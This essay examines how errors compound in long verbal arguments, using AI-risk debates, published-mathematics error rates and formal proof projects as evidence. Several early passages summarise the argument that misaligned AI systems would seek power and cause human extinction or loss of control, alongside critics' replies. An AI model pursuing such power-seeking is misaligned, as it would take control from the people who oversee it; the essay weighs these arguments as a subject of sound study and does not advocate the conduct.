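# How reliable are long informal arguments about advanced AI risk?

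## How errors accumulate in a long argument

Informed people disagree widely about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, and experiments settle only parts of the question. Both sides rely mostly on arguments in ordinary language, some as long as a book, that use many claims about technology, incentives and human behaviour to reach a conclusion about the future. How far a reader should trust such a conclusion depends partly on the subject and partly on how the chance of a mistake grows with the number of claims. Logicians and philosophers worked out that arithmetic mostly with other subjects in mind.

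A long informal argument is a chain or web of many claims in ordinary language, with no mechanical way to check each step. By contrast, *Reliability of mathematical inference* (Avigad, 2020) defends what philosophers call the standard view, that a published mathematical proof is correct if someone with enough skill and patience could expand it into a formal derivation, in which each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A reader who doubts a step can keep asking for more detail until the explanation reaches terms and inferences that the whole field accepts.

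Some philosophers of mathematics, including Weatherall and Wolfson (2024) in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, deny that correctness of this kind gives a proof its value. The paper quotes the geometer Yuri Manin, who thought that the hardest part of checking a proof is usually dealing with poor definitions that leave the reader unable to tell what the author means. Outside mathematics, such definitions are normal. Writers on AI share no fixed definition of "power" or "control", so a doubtful reader can keep asking what they mean indefinitely.

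The usual argument for AI risk goes as follows. Companies and governments will build AI systems that plan and act more capably than people, because such systems are very valuable to them. Some of these systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will pursue aims their makers did not intend. The misaligned systems will seek power by gaining resources or influence, which help with almost any aim. People will fail to stop them, and the result will be an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

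Critics usually object that these claims are not true in the strong form the conclusion requires. They argue that systems that learn from human writing absorb much of what people value, that engineers find and correct faults in weaker systems before building stronger ones, and that an agent with several aims does not sacrifice all the others for one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the last point with a bank robbery. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the rule of law.

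Both cases are long informal arguments, and the same arithmetic applies to both.

### Wrong steps, unsound arguments, false conclusions

Critics of a long argument often conflate the claims that a step is wrong, that the argument is unsound, and that the conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) defines an argument as valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are true.

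An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. A schoolchild who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes gets the right answer by a wrong step. Crossing out the threes in 13/34 also gives 1/4, but that answer is false. An argument can also be unsound when every step is valid, if it starts from a false premise. For example, the premises that whales are fish and that all fish live in water validly lead to the true conclusion that whales live in water, even though the first premise is false.

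A wrong step does not always ruin an argument. Avigad observes that mathematicians will credit a paper with proving its theorem while noting that one of its lemmas (the smaller results along the way) is misstated, provided that the repair is minor. The argument as written is strictly unsound, but a small correction makes it sound. With a verbal argument, it is harder to tell whether the repaired version is still the same argument.

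### Multiplying along the chain

Count each premise and each inference of an argument as one step. The conditional probability of a claim, written P(B | A), is its probability on the assumption that the earlier claims are true. The chain rule gives the probability that every step holds:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁)

If the steps of an argument are independent, the probability that all of them are true is the product of their separate probabilities. Twenty steps that are each 99% likely have an 82% chance of all being true. If each is 95% likely, which most people would consider a confident judgement, the chance falls to 36%.

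| Chance that each step holds | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% | 82% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |

Viteri and DeDeo (2020), in *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths*, trace the worry about accumulating errors to David Hume. They calculate that with one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than seven hundred steps is more likely than not to have failed. Thomas Reid, in *Of Reasoning*, held that the last conclusion of a chain can be no better supported than its weakest link. By the chain rule of probability, the whole chain is usually less likely to hold than its weakest link. For example, if each of twenty links is 95% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is about 36% likely.

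These figures apply most directly to a conjunctive argument, whose conclusion requires all of its listed claims to be true. Even there, independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails, the conclusion is often more probable than it would be if the claims were independent. Alvin Plantinga, a philosopher of religion, once multiplied six probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9 and concluded that a historical case for Christian doctrine could reach only about 0.35. Richard Swinburne (2004), in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, replied with the example of a box of 100 widgets, from which someone takes 90 at random and finds them all red. The chance that the other ten are also red might reasonably be 90%, although this is a conjunction of ten further claims. For that to be so, the ten claims must have an average probability of more than 98%, each given the ones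 before it. Claims that fit together well can have probabilities that high.

A reader who cannot tell how the steps depend on one another can still use a cruder bound on the conclusion's uncertainty. Patrick Suppes proved that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, a theorem reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Twenty premises that are each 1% uncertain leave the conclusion at most 20% uncertain, however the premises depend on one another. If each premise is 5% uncertain, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the conclusion's uncertainty.

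The same verbal argument can be divided into more or fewer steps. If someone splits a claim with a 90% probability into two parts correctly, each part gets a probability of about 95%, and the product is still about 90%. If they instead give every part a middling probability, the event looks less likely only because the list is longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

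The chain rule also requires terms to keep the same meaning from one step to the next. Thorstad points out that a system that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. It would be no surprise if companies deployed systems that were misaligned in this weak sense. But the claim that misaligned systems would take power from humanity is plausible only if the misalignment is far more drastic. A reader might give 95% to the claim about deployment and 70% to the claim about power, each on its most favourable reading, and multiply them to get roughly two in three. No single meaning of "misaligned" justifies both figures, so their product is not the probability of any one argument's conclusion.

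Mistakes of this sort, such as a word that shifts its meaning between two chapters, are hard to see because nothing obvious marks them as wrong. By contrast, Avigad recalls a talk in which the mathematician Jon Borwein displayed an obvious computer error, a negative total for a complicated sum whose terms were all zero or more. Borwein counted the obviousness of the error in the program's favour, since nobody would accept such an answer.

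### What remains when an argument fails

The 36% in the table is the chance that an argument is sound, which is a different quantity from the chance that its conclusion is true. A sound argument has a true conclusion by definition, whereas an unsound one may have either kind. The law of total probability puts the two possibilities together:

P(conclusion true) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × P(conclusion true | unsound)

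*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) uses a more general form for arguments that conclude with a probability instead of a flat assertion. The first term becomes the chance that the argument is sound multiplied by the probability it arrives at.

The argument has a 36% chance of being sound, but its conclusion could be true even if the argument is unsound. If the reader's other evidence would then give the conclusion a 50% chance, its total probability is 68%. If that evidence would give it 90%, the total is 94%, and at 10% it is 42%. The reader's other evidence can therefore matter more than the argument. But strong evidence against the conclusion, as in the 10% case, is also evidence that some step is wrong, even if nobody can find which one, so a reader who has such evidence should lower the 36%.

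*Justification and the Growth of Error* (Roush 2013) gives the example of a driver who is 80% sure that a certain mechanic is right 90% of the time. The mechanic recommends a new battery, and multiplying the two figures gives a 72% chance that the car needs one. But the car may need a battery even if the driver has misjudged the mechanic. Roush puts that chance at 50%, which adds ten percentage points and brings the total to 82%. If error could only accumulate, an art buyer who consulted an expert would, paradoxically, always end up less secure than before, because the expert's check is one more fallible step. Roush answers that the buyer wants to know whether the painting is authentic, not whether every step behind that judgement is perfect. A fallible check can raise the probability that the painting is authentic even though it adds another step that might go wrong.

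The same formula can be used to work out how far a refutation should lower someone's confidence. Suppose an accountant writes a twenty-step memo arguing that a firm will run out of cash by March. The owner already thought this 30% likely on general grounds, such as the bank balance and late-paying customers. The owner thinks the memo is 60% likely to be sound, and so moves to 72% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3). A colleague then discovers that step eleven counts an invoice twice, which invalidates every later step. The owner should go back to about 30%, not to zero, because the general grounds haven't changed. A little under 30% might be right if the accountant had searched hard for a good argument and this was the best one available.

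Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments for catastrophic power-seeking by AI do not establish it. A reader who agrees has one less reason to expect a catastrophe and must rely on other evidence, which may point either way. Concluding that advanced AI is safe would require separate support. Likewise, refuting a sceptic's argument removes a reason to think AI is safe but does not show that it is dangerous.

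### Separate routes to one conclusion

Some arguments are disjunctive, meaning that the conclusion holds if any one of several routes to it works. Suppose two independent arguments support the same conclusion and each is 60% likely to be sound. The chance that both fail is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, so the chance that at least one is sound is 84%. Avigad gives an example with three independent routes that each fail a quarter of the time, so all three fail only once in 64.

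The arrangement of the steps can matter more than their number. At 1% error per step, a single chain of twenty steps fails 18% of the time. If the same steps form two separate chains of ten, each sufficient for the conclusion, the chance that both fail is less than 1%. Viteri and DeDeo looked for this kind of structure in 48 proofs written with Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and in four texts by human authors. They mapped which claims rest on which and modelled how belief would spread through the network, from premises to conclusions and back. At a 1% error rate per step, average belief in the final theorem stayed above 90% in every case, even in networks of more than ten thousand claims. Spinoza's *Ethics*, the only work of philosophy in the sample, had the lowest average, at 90.6%.

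The book scores fairly well, though few people now accept its metaphysics. The model describes how reasoners become confident, and Viteri and DeDeo stress that it fits false beliefs as well as true ones. A densely cross-linked argument about AI may convince readers for the same reason, particularly those who already find the conclusion plausible and treat that as evidence for the premises.

If two arguments share a premise, the chance that at least one is sound is lower than the 84% calculated for independent arguments. Suppose both rely on a premise that is 75% likely to be true, and the rest of each argument is independently 80% likely to hold. Each argument is still 60% likely to be sound, but at least one succeeds only if the shared premise is true and the rest of at least one argument holds. The chance of that is 0.75 × 0.96, or 72%. Adding more arguments that rely on the same premise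 could never raise it above 75%.

*Is an Intelligence Explosion a Disjunctive or Conjunctive Event?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this complaint about the Singularity Institute, an early organisation concerned with AI risk. The institute's supporters described their case as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. For example, Mary will go to the supermarket if she is hungry, or thirsty, or needs a coffee machine, so the trip seems almost certain, but she also needs money and the shop has to be open. According to the post, the many routes to dangerous AI likewise all relied on an unexamined premise about explosive self-improvement. One commenter replied that anybody can rewrite such a claim as either a list of alternatives or a list of requirements. That seems right, so the label "disjunctive" is of little use until the reader knows which premise, if false,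 would rule out every route.

Arguments for survival have the same structure and the same weakness. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) begins with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. It then describes four "survival stories", each of which makes one premise false, so humanity survives if any one of them comes true. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true and the four are independent, the chance that all four fail is about 6%. That figure is too low if a single cause, such as a race between rival states, could make several stories fail together. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) argues that for a reader with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relations between the layers of protection make doom more probable than it first appears. The list of four may also omit a way of surviving,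 in which case the chance that all four fail overstates the danger.

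## One reviewer's 84 papers: how often published proofs are wrong

It is very hard to measure how often the steps of an argument in ordinary language fail, because readers disagree about which steps are wrong. Errors are easier to measure in published mathematics. Mathematicians define their terms, a referee normally looks at a paper before a journal accepts it, and experts who study a faulty step usually come to agree that it is faulty. If mathematicians still make serious mistakes in a sizeable share of their papers under these conditions, it would be surprising for writers on the future of AI to do better in arguments of similar length.

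Mathematicians have rarely measured how often their published papers contain errors. One of the few figures comes from *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (2022), and it depends on one reviewer, George Bergman, an algebraist at the University of California, Berkeley. Bergman reviewed published articles for *Mathematical Reviews*. According to Lamport, few of its reviewers read the papers closely, but Bergman did, and he found errors in many of them.

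### From 51 reviews to 84

Lamport defined an error as a false statement, in a proof or a result, that the paper's author believed to be true. This excludes typing mistakes, since an author who prints a plus sign for a minus does not believe the printed formula. Lamport also tried to count only serious errors, not ones that were easy to correct. He would not have counted a slightly misstated lemma, which Avigad says mathematicians readily forgive.

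By 1993 Lamport had gone through the 51 reviews Bergman had written up to then and judged that 17 of them, exactly a third, reported errors. About 25 years after that count, with the reviews now online, Lamport repeated the exercise for all 84 that Bergman ever wrote. This time 28 reported errors, again exactly a third. In 11 of those 28 papers, a stated result was itself wrong.

| | First 51 reviews | Other 33 reviews | All 84 reviews |
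|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a serious error | 17 (33%) | 11 (33%) | 28 (33%) |
| Papers with a false result | 8 (16%) | 3 (9%) | 11 (13%) |

That leaves 17 papers with faulty proofs of results that Bergman did not report to be false. In the formula for combining sound and unsound arguments, this means about 67% of the papers were sound, and up to 61% of the unsound ones still had true results. In total, Bergman's careful reading turned up no false results in 73 of the 84 papers, or 87%.

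Other evidence that results can hold when their proofs fail is anecdotal. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* retells a story about the collected papers of the mathematician David Hilbert. The publishers found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them, which took three years. She did not have to make major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that was beyond repair. Gwern thinks mathematicians have a good sense of what is true before they can prove it, so a bad proof often leads to a result they had good reason to expect. In psychology, by contrast, Gwern thinks bad methods usually produce wrong findings. Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, told Gwern that this instinct is probably specific to mathematics and that risk assessment seems to have no equivalent. If so, we can't assume the 61% applies to unsound arguments about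 AI.

Two of the false results in the first batch were false because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found errors. Their authors may have reasoned correctly from the results they cited. Richard Brent's *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) describes a similar case. In 2016 a refereed journal published a false formula about prime numbers by Vassilev-Missana. Five years later Léo Agélas built on its argument in a preprint that claimed to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, and Brent, trying to follow the proof, traced the fault back to the formula. One way to refute the formula was to compute both sides for a single value, which gave 1.2159 on the left and 1.2230 on the right.

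### How far one reviewer's papers can be trusted

Suppose for a moment that the 84 papers were a random draw from a large literature. If a fraction p of n papers contains an error, a standard formula gives the range of underlying rates that fit the count:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The 95% confidence interval (z = 1.96) is roughly 24% to 44% for papers with a serious error and 7% to 22% for papers with a false result. The sample is large enough to rule out serious errors being very rare in papers like these, but too small to tell whether the rate is a quarter or two fifths.

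Converting an error rate per paper into a rate per step requires guessing how many steps a paper has. If a typical paper has a hundred steps that fail independently, a one-third chance of at least one serious error implies an error rate of about 0.4% per step. For a twenty-step verbal argument to have a 90% chance of being sound, its error rate must be about 0.5% per step, which is close to what these algebraists achieved. If a typical paper has only twenty steps, the algebraists' rate would be 2% per step, and a twenty-step verbal argument of the same quality would be sound two times in three.

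The papers were all in ring theory, Bergman's area of expertise, so they were not a random sample. Ring theory studies systems in which one can add and multiply roughly as with whole numbers. Lamport knows of no reason why other fields should be very different, but has no figures for them. Some of the papers also depend on others. Lamport noticed that two supposedly clean papers only corrected mistakes Bergman had reported earlier, and so did not belong in the count. If those two and the two with inherited errors are excluded, 26 of the remaining 80 papers have serious errors and 9 have false results, so the rates hardly change.

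Bergman's unusual care exposed more of the errors in these papers but did not add to them. Bergman presumably still missed some, so the true figure for these papers may be above a third. An ordinary reviewer would probably notice far fewer mistakes.

The classification is more doubtful. Lamport had to judge from each review what the author had believed and how hard the error would be to repair. On the second pass through the first 51 reviews, Lamport could not decide about one and classed it as no error to reach 17 again, then cited the agreement between the two counts as a reason for confidence. Counting that review as an error would have given 18, which is still close, but the same person made both counts, and equal totals could include different papers. Lamport has asked other people to classify the reviews independently, which would provide stronger evidence than a third count by Lamport.

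Lamport, who made the count, misreported it in several talks. He said that about a third of published, refereed papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said "incorrect proofs or theorems", and he apologised for this in *Errors in Proofs* (2019). His mistake made incorrect theorems sound about two and a half times as common as Bergman's reviews suggest.

An older, higher figure has also changed as people repeated it. Philip Davis wrote in 1972 that a former editor of *Mathematical Reviews* had said, "somewhat in jest", that half of all printed mathematics papers are flawed. Christian Greiffenhagen (2023), in *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, quotes the remark and keeps the words "somewhat in jest". Frans and Kosolosky (2014), in *Mathematical Proofs in Practice*, attribute to Davis himself the claim that half of published proofs contain errors. In Gwern's version,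 Ralph Boas, speaking of his time as an editor of *Mathematical Reviews*, says that most new results are true but perhaps half the proofs are wrong. These versions may all go back to one conversation, and none of them includes a count of flawed papers or proofs.

### Corrections, lists and machines

Lamport searched for other data and found only one relevant paper, Joseph Grcar's 2013 article in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* on errors and corrections. Grcar divided the number of published corrections and commentaries by the number of published articles (Heyman and Maerten, 2020, *Correction notices in psychology*). This ratio was significantly lower in mathematics than in other disciplines. Grcar suggests that a culture of perfection discourages mathematicians from discussing their mistakes, and he did not infer that they make fewer of them (passage reproduced by the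 blogger gaddeswarup, 2013, *Errors in mathematics literature*).

A correction rate misses every error that nobody corrects in print, and it includes corrections that hardly matter. Heyman and Maerten read 214 correction notices from three psychology journals and found that only 65 changed any results. Just three of those 65 acknowledged a change to the main conclusion. Many of the other 149 dealt with things like authors' affiliations or funding statements. A discipline can therefore have a high correction rate because its authors are fussy about small details, and the low rate in mathematics is compatible with serious errors in a third of papers.

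The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, in *Proof errors*, keeps a list of mistakes in published proofs, with entries up to October 2026. Bernstein complains that Wikipedia's list consists mainly of old cases, which could make readers think the problem has gone away. His newer cases include a 2004 proof about OCB2, an encryption scheme that had become an international standard. In 2018, Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof and devised practical attacks on the scheme. In an October 2026 entry, the company Axiom Math gives counterexamples to more than thirty published claims connected with the classification of finite simple groups, one of the largest joint projects in mathematics.

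The list shows that serious errors still occur and that some have consequences outside mathematics. It can't be used to estimate an error rate, because Bernstein does not record how many papers turned out to be correct and says the list is incomplete. It also includes disproportionately many errors from cryptography, where attackers have a strong motive to find flaws. Lamport's count is one of the entries, so the list and the count are not entirely independent evidence.

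In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (2026), Alonso Castillo-Ramirez, a mathematician at the University of Guadalajara, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers over several months. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five by hand. If "a few dozen" means between 30 and 60, that is 8% to 17% of the papers. Some of the five contained theorems with counterexamples. In another, which Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, the AI found that the proof of one theorem misdescribed some of the objects involved, though the theorem still appeared to hold.

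Castillo-Ramirez does not know how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers, so five is a minimum. The papers were not chosen at random, since Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a calculation in the co-written paper was right. Confirming a reported error is much faster than checking a whole paper. If somebody reports that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, an expert can check that in minutes, but checking every proof in the paper could take weeks.

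Without that human confirmation, a machine's count is hard to interpret. In *From Euler to Today*, the mathematician Igor Rivin (2025) ran an automated check on tens of thousands of papers and reports error rates from 3.6% in geometric topology to 13.6% in a category for history and general articles. Rivin gives examples but reports no systematic human check of the flags. Seven of the flagged papers are by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler, and in four of these the verdict is that Euler and the AI system were both wrong. In a fifth, Euler's argument was only incomplete, which Lamport might not have counted as an error. Rivin also gives the error rate in category theory as 0% in some places and 6.1% in others. These rates are lower than Lamport's, but the system may have both missed real errors and flagged errors that weren't there.

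### Why errors stay in print

Journals usually ask only one referee to check whether a mathematical paper is correct. Greiffenhagen interviewed 87 journal editors, who estimated that a referee spends eight to ten hours on a paper on average, though some papers take weeks. Many said that when they referee, they look for the steps where they expect trouble and accept the rest if it seems plausible, rather than reading line by line. One had recently reviewed a 34-page paper, found the first part excellent and simply believed the second. Referees also tend to check papers by well-known authors less closely. Checking selectively is a reasonable use of scarce time, but steps that look routine to the referee probably looked routine to the author too, and honest mistakes are likely to be in those steps.

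Frans and Kosolosky cite a small survey in which 11 editors said what referees should do. Five wanted referees to check every proof in detail, and six wanted them to check some. One of the five added that in practice they were happy with a referee who checked some.

Even eminent judges can miss a fatal error, as Brent's account of Henri Poincaré's prize essay shows. In 1888 Poincaré entered a competition with a paper on the motion of three bodies under gravity, and a committee of three leading mathematicians awarded it the prize. The error emerged only because Edvard Phragmén, a sub-editor preparing the paper for the printer, kept asking about passages that were hard to follow. The journal had already printed the paper by the time Poincaré admitted the mistake, and it had to recall nearly all the copies.

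After publication, most mistakes are found when somebody tries to use the result. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees recalled a doctoral student who was presenting a theorem at the blackboard when the supervisor saw that it could not be true. The student's own calculations were right, but they relied on a published paper that was wrong. Authors often find their own mistakes when they return to an old result to build on it. If nobody reuses a paper, its mistakes may never be found.

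Most of the editors thought that serious mistakes are rare and that the community eventually finds any in important papers. Their view differs from Lamport's third partly because they meant mistakes that destroy a result. Even so, Bergman found false results in 13% of papers, which is more than "rare" suggests. However, the editors mostly spoke about highly ranked journals, and they hear only about errors that somebody discovers.

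Even when mathematicians know and use a result, they can take decades to find an error in it. Bernstein's list includes a theorem that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961, which many people knew and used before Amnon Neeman described a counterexample in 2002. It also includes a 1970 argument by Baker that later papers extended. Julien Duval noticed a flaw in Baker's argument nearly half a century later, and the claim turned out to be false.

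Long use is an even weaker test of verbal arguments than of proofs, and it should add much less to a reader's confidence in them. A false lemma can eventually lead to a contradiction that forces someone to look for the mistake. A doubtful claim about how companies will behave under competition will seldom do so, because it is loose enough to fit most of what happens.

A published error may go uncorrected even after someone finds it. Frans and Kosolosky point out that referees work anonymously and earn no credit for checking proofs, and mathematicians build their careers on new results. Journals often have no policy that invites corrections, and according to Grcar, some privately advise authors to post them on their own websites. Theodore Hill found a number of counterexamples to a 2006 article in the *Notices*. The editors printed a correction that left out many of the flaws and added a new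 false claim, even though Hill had sent them a counterexample to it. More than two years later, Hill was still trying to get the counterexamples published.

Many corrections therefore end up outside the journals, so a mathematician who reads only the original paper won't see them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *More Wrong Things I Said in Papers*, recalls reporting four errors in one blog post because that was easier than submitting separate notices to journals. Ten years after publishing a paper, gaddeswarup and a co-author were still compiling a list of its mistakes. Bergman's field has an unofficial website, *Errata for ring theory literature*, where anyone can report a false claim or a serious gap in a proof.

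## A false lemma from 1976: what formal checking finds in trusted mathematics

A referee who checks only the suspicious steps in a proof will miss an error in a step that looks routine. Proof assistants, which are programs that check formal proofs, check every step. Mathematicians have used them on several famous results, and these projects are some of the best evidence on what happens to a trusted conclusion when someone checks the whole argument for it.

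### How a proof assistant works

The user of a proof assistant writes definitions, a statement and a proof in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, then checks that each line of the proof follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. Mathematicians usually only assume they could write the formal derivation that Avigad describes, but here it exists as a file. Lean, which dates from 2013, is the most widely used proof assistant in mathematics, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

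Viteri and DeDeo give a small example from Coq, an older proof assistant. The user defines "even" by two rules: zero is even, and if n is even then so is n + 2. Applying the second rule to zero proves that 2 is even. The user then proves that the sum of any two even numbers is even, and combines these results to show that 2 + 2 is even. The formal proof of a research theorem works the same way with far more pieces, and the kernel rejects the proof if any piece is missing.

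A mathematician writing for people can leave out conditions that any reader would supply. Fermat's Last Theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number of three or higher. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a blog post by the number theorist Kevin Buzzard, gives a formal version that omits "positive", an omission a human reader would probably not notice. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false and nobody could prove it.

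Research papers leave out much more than this. *FormaTheoria* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties of using AI to formalise a large body of work on finite groups. Authors assume conditions without stating them, two books use the same name for different objects, and a result cited in passing may depend on a long series of others. When a proof fails the formal check, the team has to work out whether the fault is in the translation, a missing earlier result or the published source, and this is how it finds errors in the literature.

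A proof that Lean accepts could still be wrong if Lean has a bug. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits (2026) showed a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug, which a later version fixes. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement faithfully translates the ordinary one. But a sceptic can check the program, the statement and its definitions without reading the millions of lines of proof. To check a long informal argument, a sceptic has to read all of it.

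### Roby's lemma

Buzzard, who works at Imperial College London, has led a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem since 2024. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s, and Buzzard's team is following a more modern version of the proof. That version draws on many branches of mathematics that nobody had yet written in Lean, so the team has to translate those first.

One of these branches is crystalline cohomology, which studies equations in number systems where adding up p copies of 1 gives zero, for some prime number p. Ordinary algebra often uses expressions like xⁿ/n!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. In these systems n! equals zero once n reaches p, so the division is impossible. Mathematicians instead use "divided powers", substitutes that obey the rules xⁿ/n! would have obeyed. Norbert Roby worked out much of their theory.

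In 2024 Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández accidentally found an error in this theory while translating it into Lean. In a list of proof errors, Bernstein traces it to Lemma 8 of a 1976 paper by Roby and quotes Buzzard's judgement that the lemma "seems to be false". Later authors had relied on Roby for basic facts about divided powers, so the published foundations of crystalline cohomology contained a gap. An appendix to a 1978 book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus covers the same topic, but it also contains errors.

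The lemma was apparently false, but specialists did not expect the theory that relied on it to collapse, because mathematicians had used the theory for decades without running into contradictions. They were right, and the proof was repaired by the end of the year.

In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic set its model Claude to work on Fermat's Last Theorem, and Claude completed a Lean proof in eleven days, ahead of Buzzard's team. The only mathematics people wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory when he tried to check the proof's 13 million lines, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, and the check succeeded.

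Buzzard put the chance that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, and thought Claude's formal version added nothing to the mathematics. Claude's proof followed a 1995 exposition of Wiles's argument rather than Buzzard's own route, as Buzzard explains in *FLT* (Xena), so it confirms Fermat's Last Theorem but not everything in the modern version of the proof.

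### Checks with other outcomes

The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky took up formal proof partly because of errors in his own work, which he described in a 2014 essay. Around 2000, while lecturing on a paper he had written in 1993, he discovered that a key lemma was wrong. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars without noticing the error. In 2006 he published a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for the main results.

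In a second case, Carlos Simpson argued in 1998 that the main theorem of an earlier paper by Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov could not be true. Voevodsky kept believing the proof until 2013, when he accepted that Simpson was right. People found both errors without a proof assistant. Bernstein quotes Voevodsky's explanation that such mistakes last because almost nobody checks a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author and resembles correct ones.

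The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied on long computer calculations, and after years of work the referees said they were only 99% certain of it. Hales then led a project called Flyspeck to formalise the proof, which took about 20 work-years, according to Nie and colleagues. The team reorganised the argument and corrected errors in the original text, but found nothing that cast doubt on the conjecture.

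In December 2020 Peter Scholze, another Fields Medallist, challenged others to formalise one of his own theorems, about "liquid vector spaces", part of a new approach to geometry. He thought it might be his most important result and wanted to be sure of it. About a dozen mathematicians and several computer scientists took up the challenge, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and found only slight imprecisions.

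Axiom Math's project, on the classification of finite simple groups, was far larger. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, roughly as prime numbers are for whole numbers, and the classification theorem lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

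The classification had needed repairs before. In 1983, mathematicians announced that it was complete, but Nie and colleagues note that one case remained open for more than two decades, until Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with a two-volume work. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later dealt with another case that the proof had left out.

In October 2026 Axiom announced that its staff, directing dozens of AI agents, had formalised the whole classification in 24 days. Most of the problems they found in the published papers were small, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions. Axiom describes 34 of them as noteworthy. The counterexamples on Bernstein's list come from the accompanying paper.

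The most serious error concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies "unbalanced" groups and helps to show that no simple group is missing from the list. Every finite group G has an odd part, written O(G), which is its largest normal subgroup with an odd number of elements. (A subgroup is a smaller group inside G, and a normal one fits into G in a particularly regular way.) If an element t has no effect when applied twice, the elements that give the same result when combined with t in either order form a subgroup, which has its own odd part. G is unbalanced if, for some such t, that odd part is not contained in O(G) (Cook 2026, *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*).

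Walter's 1986 proof of this theorem depends on a false claim. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, gives the counterexample as PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. Axiom worked with Solomon and Richard Lyons, two experts on the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap, using a theory Solomon had published in 1976. The Unbalanced Group Theorem and the classification are both true.

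The formal statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard writes on Xena that he has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. A mistake in one of those definitions would probably have made the list incomplete, so the statement would have been false and would have had no proof.

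| Result | Formal check | What was wrong | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crystalline cohomology | Part of the Fermat project | A lemma, apparently false | True, after a repair |
| Voevodsky's 1993 paper | None | A key lemma | True, with a weaker lemma |
| Kapranov and Voevodsky's theorem | None | The theorem itself | False |
| Kepler conjecture | About 500,000 lines, 11 years | Errors in the text, none fatal | True |
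| Scholze's liquid theorem | About 90,000 lines, 18 months | Slight imprecisions | True |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million lines, 24 days | More than 30 claims | True, with a new proof of one part |

Thirty-four noteworthy problems are few for a work the size of the classification. Even if each was in a different article, they would affect less than 7% of the articles, well below the one-third that Lamport counted in Bergman's reviews. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Axiom was trying to produce a working proof rather than measure an error rate, and its agents may have bypassed some faults without recording them.

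Still, 34 problems in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages. If faults occur independently at that rate, the chance that a proof of this length contains none is less than one in a hundred trillion. The published proof was unsound, as multiplying probabilities along the chain suggests, but the theorem is true.

### Why the theorems usually hold

Mathematicians mostly formalise famous results that they are already almost certain about. Hardly anyone would spend eleven years formalising a theorem they expected to be false. The table is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary published theorems are true, and even weaker evidence about the conclusions of verbal arguments.

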